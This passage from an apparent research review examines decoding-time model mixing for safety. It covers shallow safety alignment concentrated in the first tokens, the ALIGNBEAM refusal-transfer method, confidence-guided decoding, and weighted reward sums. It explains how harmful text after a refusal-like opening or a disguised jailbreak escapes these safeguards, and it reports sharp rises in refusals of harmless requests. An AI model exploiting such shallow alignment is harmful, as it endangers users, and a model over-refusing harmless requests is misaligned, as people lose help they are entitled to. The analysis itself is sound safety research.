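Higher reward sometimes came with worse text. The overall quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose. In another example, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments about student debt into prose without adding anything. At $\lambda = 0.011$, it added a claim about low-income borrowers. At $\lambda = 2$, it kept to the arguments, but at 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

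Adjusting the mixing strength doesn't always change performance smoothly. In the later ThinkLogit experiments, guidance at half strength produced lower accuracy than either no guidance or full guidance. ThinkLogit transfers a small model's training to a larger one, so the derivation for a model and its own reference doesn't apply to it. But tests on short summaries could also miss problems that appear only over several thousand tokens.

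### Why the first few tokens matter

The derivation assumes that each member has learned its reward for every complete response, but safety training often doesn't achieve this. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens.

Their explanation is that a language model tends to continue whatever it has begun. A base model with no safety training may rarely start with "Sorry, I cannot", but once those words are in the response, it can finish the refusal without help. When training increases the probability of a token, the gradient on its logit is proportional to one minus its current probability. That factor is 0.99 for a first refusal token with a probability of 1%, but only 0.01 for a later token that already has a probability of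 99%. Training therefore mainly changes the choice to refuse and leaves the later text largely as it was.

Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two base Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of response. But it levelled off around 0.5, while their theorem assumes values close to 1. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the measurement supports a weaker concentration than the theorem describes.

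This matters for products because a member's log-probability ratio to its reference, $\log p_i(y)/\pi_0(y)$, is supposed to represent its reward. If safety training changes only the opening, nearly all of that ratio comes from the first few tokens. A harmful passage later in the response then barely lowers the ratio, although the intended reward would penalise it heavily. Another member may begin an answer that the safety-trained model would have refused, as in the "ab" counterexample. The safety-trained model may then do little to stop it, because adding rewards can't supply a preference that a member never learned.

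Lyu and colleagues propose training models to return to a refusal after harmful text anywhere in a response. A model trained this way would be more useful in a mixture, but their experiments don't test this.

### Lending refusals to another model

The same concentration can be useful, because mixing in a safe model for a few tokens may be enough to produce a refusal. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this to protect models that have lost their safety training or never had it. At the start of a response, the method takes the 50 most likely next tokens from a safety-trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. It converts each to text and looks for a matching token in the other model's vocabulary, dropping any that would need more than one token. It then averages the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens.

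The method generates three openings this way, each usually six tokens long. The other model completes each one alone, and a small judge model picks the safest. The sum-of-rewards derivation doesn't apply because the method averages the two models' probabilities rather than multiplying them. The safety-trained model also has more influence than its weight alone would give it, since only tokens from its list can appear in the openings.

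Across five pairs of models, the share of responses containing a refusal phrase rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard part of HarmBench. Chawla and colleagues call this a conservative measure of the safety gain, but the gain was smaller when measured with HarmBench's own judge. The share of responses rated harmless rose from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench. The base models had often written incoherent text, which contains no refusal but isn't harmful either.

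One set of tests varied the number of mixed steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no safety training. The model refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests alone, 30.4% when the method only chose among different first tokens, and 92.7% with three mixed steps. Mixing for more than six steps added only about four points on the two benchmarks combined. Raising the safety-trained model's weight above one half also added little, so the weight does not control the effect gradually here.

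The mathematics model in the study was an exception. After six mixed tokens, it began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, so the researchers had to mix for 20 tokens. The method also barely helped against WildJailbreak, a collection of longer, disguised requests. It raised the refusal rate there from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this small gain to harm that appears after the mixed opening.

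Two comparisons suggest that much of the benefit doesn't depend on transferring the safety-trained model's values. When they replaced that model with its base version, refusal rates were still about 25% to 52% on the harmful tests, and safety training added roughly another 25 points. Starting every response with a fixed opening worked about as well as mixing:

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench refusals | HarmBench refusals | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests) |
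|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixed opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% |

Refusals of harmless requests doubled on OR-Bench-Hard. On XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, they rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. The specialists lost only 0.4 percentage points on arithmetic and on medical questions, but those tests used a version of the method that needs less compute, with one opening and no judge.

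### When the guide is as lost as the model it guides

Other methods use the second model wherever the first is uncertain. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studied a method in which a small aligned model supplies the next token whenever the larger base model's top choice has a probability below a set threshold. The small models had about 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the base models had 8 or 9 billion.

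Results varied widely between pairs, and pairs that used more guidance tended to score lower. The correlation was statistically significant on three of six benchmarks, and pairs generally did worse when the guide wrote more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues argue that positions that are hard for the large model are often hard for the guide too, and that a bad suggestion then makes the text stranger, which leads to more uncertainty and more guidance.

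A high rate of guidance could be a symptom of poor results rather than their cause, and one of the paper's tests supports this. Ignoring the guide once it had written 15% of the tokens lowered arithmetic accuracy for all four pairs, by 2 to 9 points. How much the models' likely tokens agreed didn't predict success, although nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Their remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' predictions at uncertain positions instead of letting the guide choose the token. The guide's weight is its highest token probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities, plus a small bonus if the base model also supports the guide's choice. If the base model's top token has a probability of 0.3 and the guide's has 0.9, the guide gets a weight of about 0.75. Because the weight is based on confidence, a guide that is confidently wrong still gets most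 of the weight.

The headline gain of up to 50% is a rise from 10% to 15% on a sample of 100 XSTest questions. On the full test sets, the gains were between 0% and 4% and mostly within the margin of error. The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. With the older method, one pair scored 3% on the XSTest sample and 52% on the full set. That gap is far too large for a random sample, so the scoring or the questions must have differed. The study is less useful as evidence for a particular repair than as a warning that an aligned guide can make a model worse.

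### Higher reward, refusal and honesty

A weighted sum of rewards lets a high score on one value offset a low score on another. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 for both. With equal weights, the dangerous answer has the higher mean, 1 versus 0. Even a perfect product of perfectly trained models would favor it. In the three-goal experiment by Shi and colleagues, the mixture scored 0.50 for harmlessness, far below the harmlessness model's 1.62. Consensus sampling instead limits the probability of unsafe outputs, however useful they are.

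The experiments measured different things:

| Study | Reward or preference | Refusal or toxicity | Truthfulness | Goals over a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | reward models | toxicity | through reward models | no |
| Wang and colleagues | language-model judges | harmlessness win rate | no | no |
| Liu and colleagues | reward and language-model judge | example only | examples only | no |
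| Chawla and colleagues | no | refusal and harmfulness | no | no |
| Gan and colleagues | no | safety benchmarks | TruthfulQA | no |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A model can avoid these and still mislead a user about what it has done or why, so the benchmark covers only part of honesty.

There is no evidence on whether mixed models keep stable goals. The ALIGNBEAM tests used single requests of at most 200 tokens, and the method mixes only the opening of a reply. In a conversation, the system would have to mix again at the start of each reply, after a growing history that one model had mostly written alone. Nobody has tested whether a mixture that refuses a request at first still refuses it many replies later.
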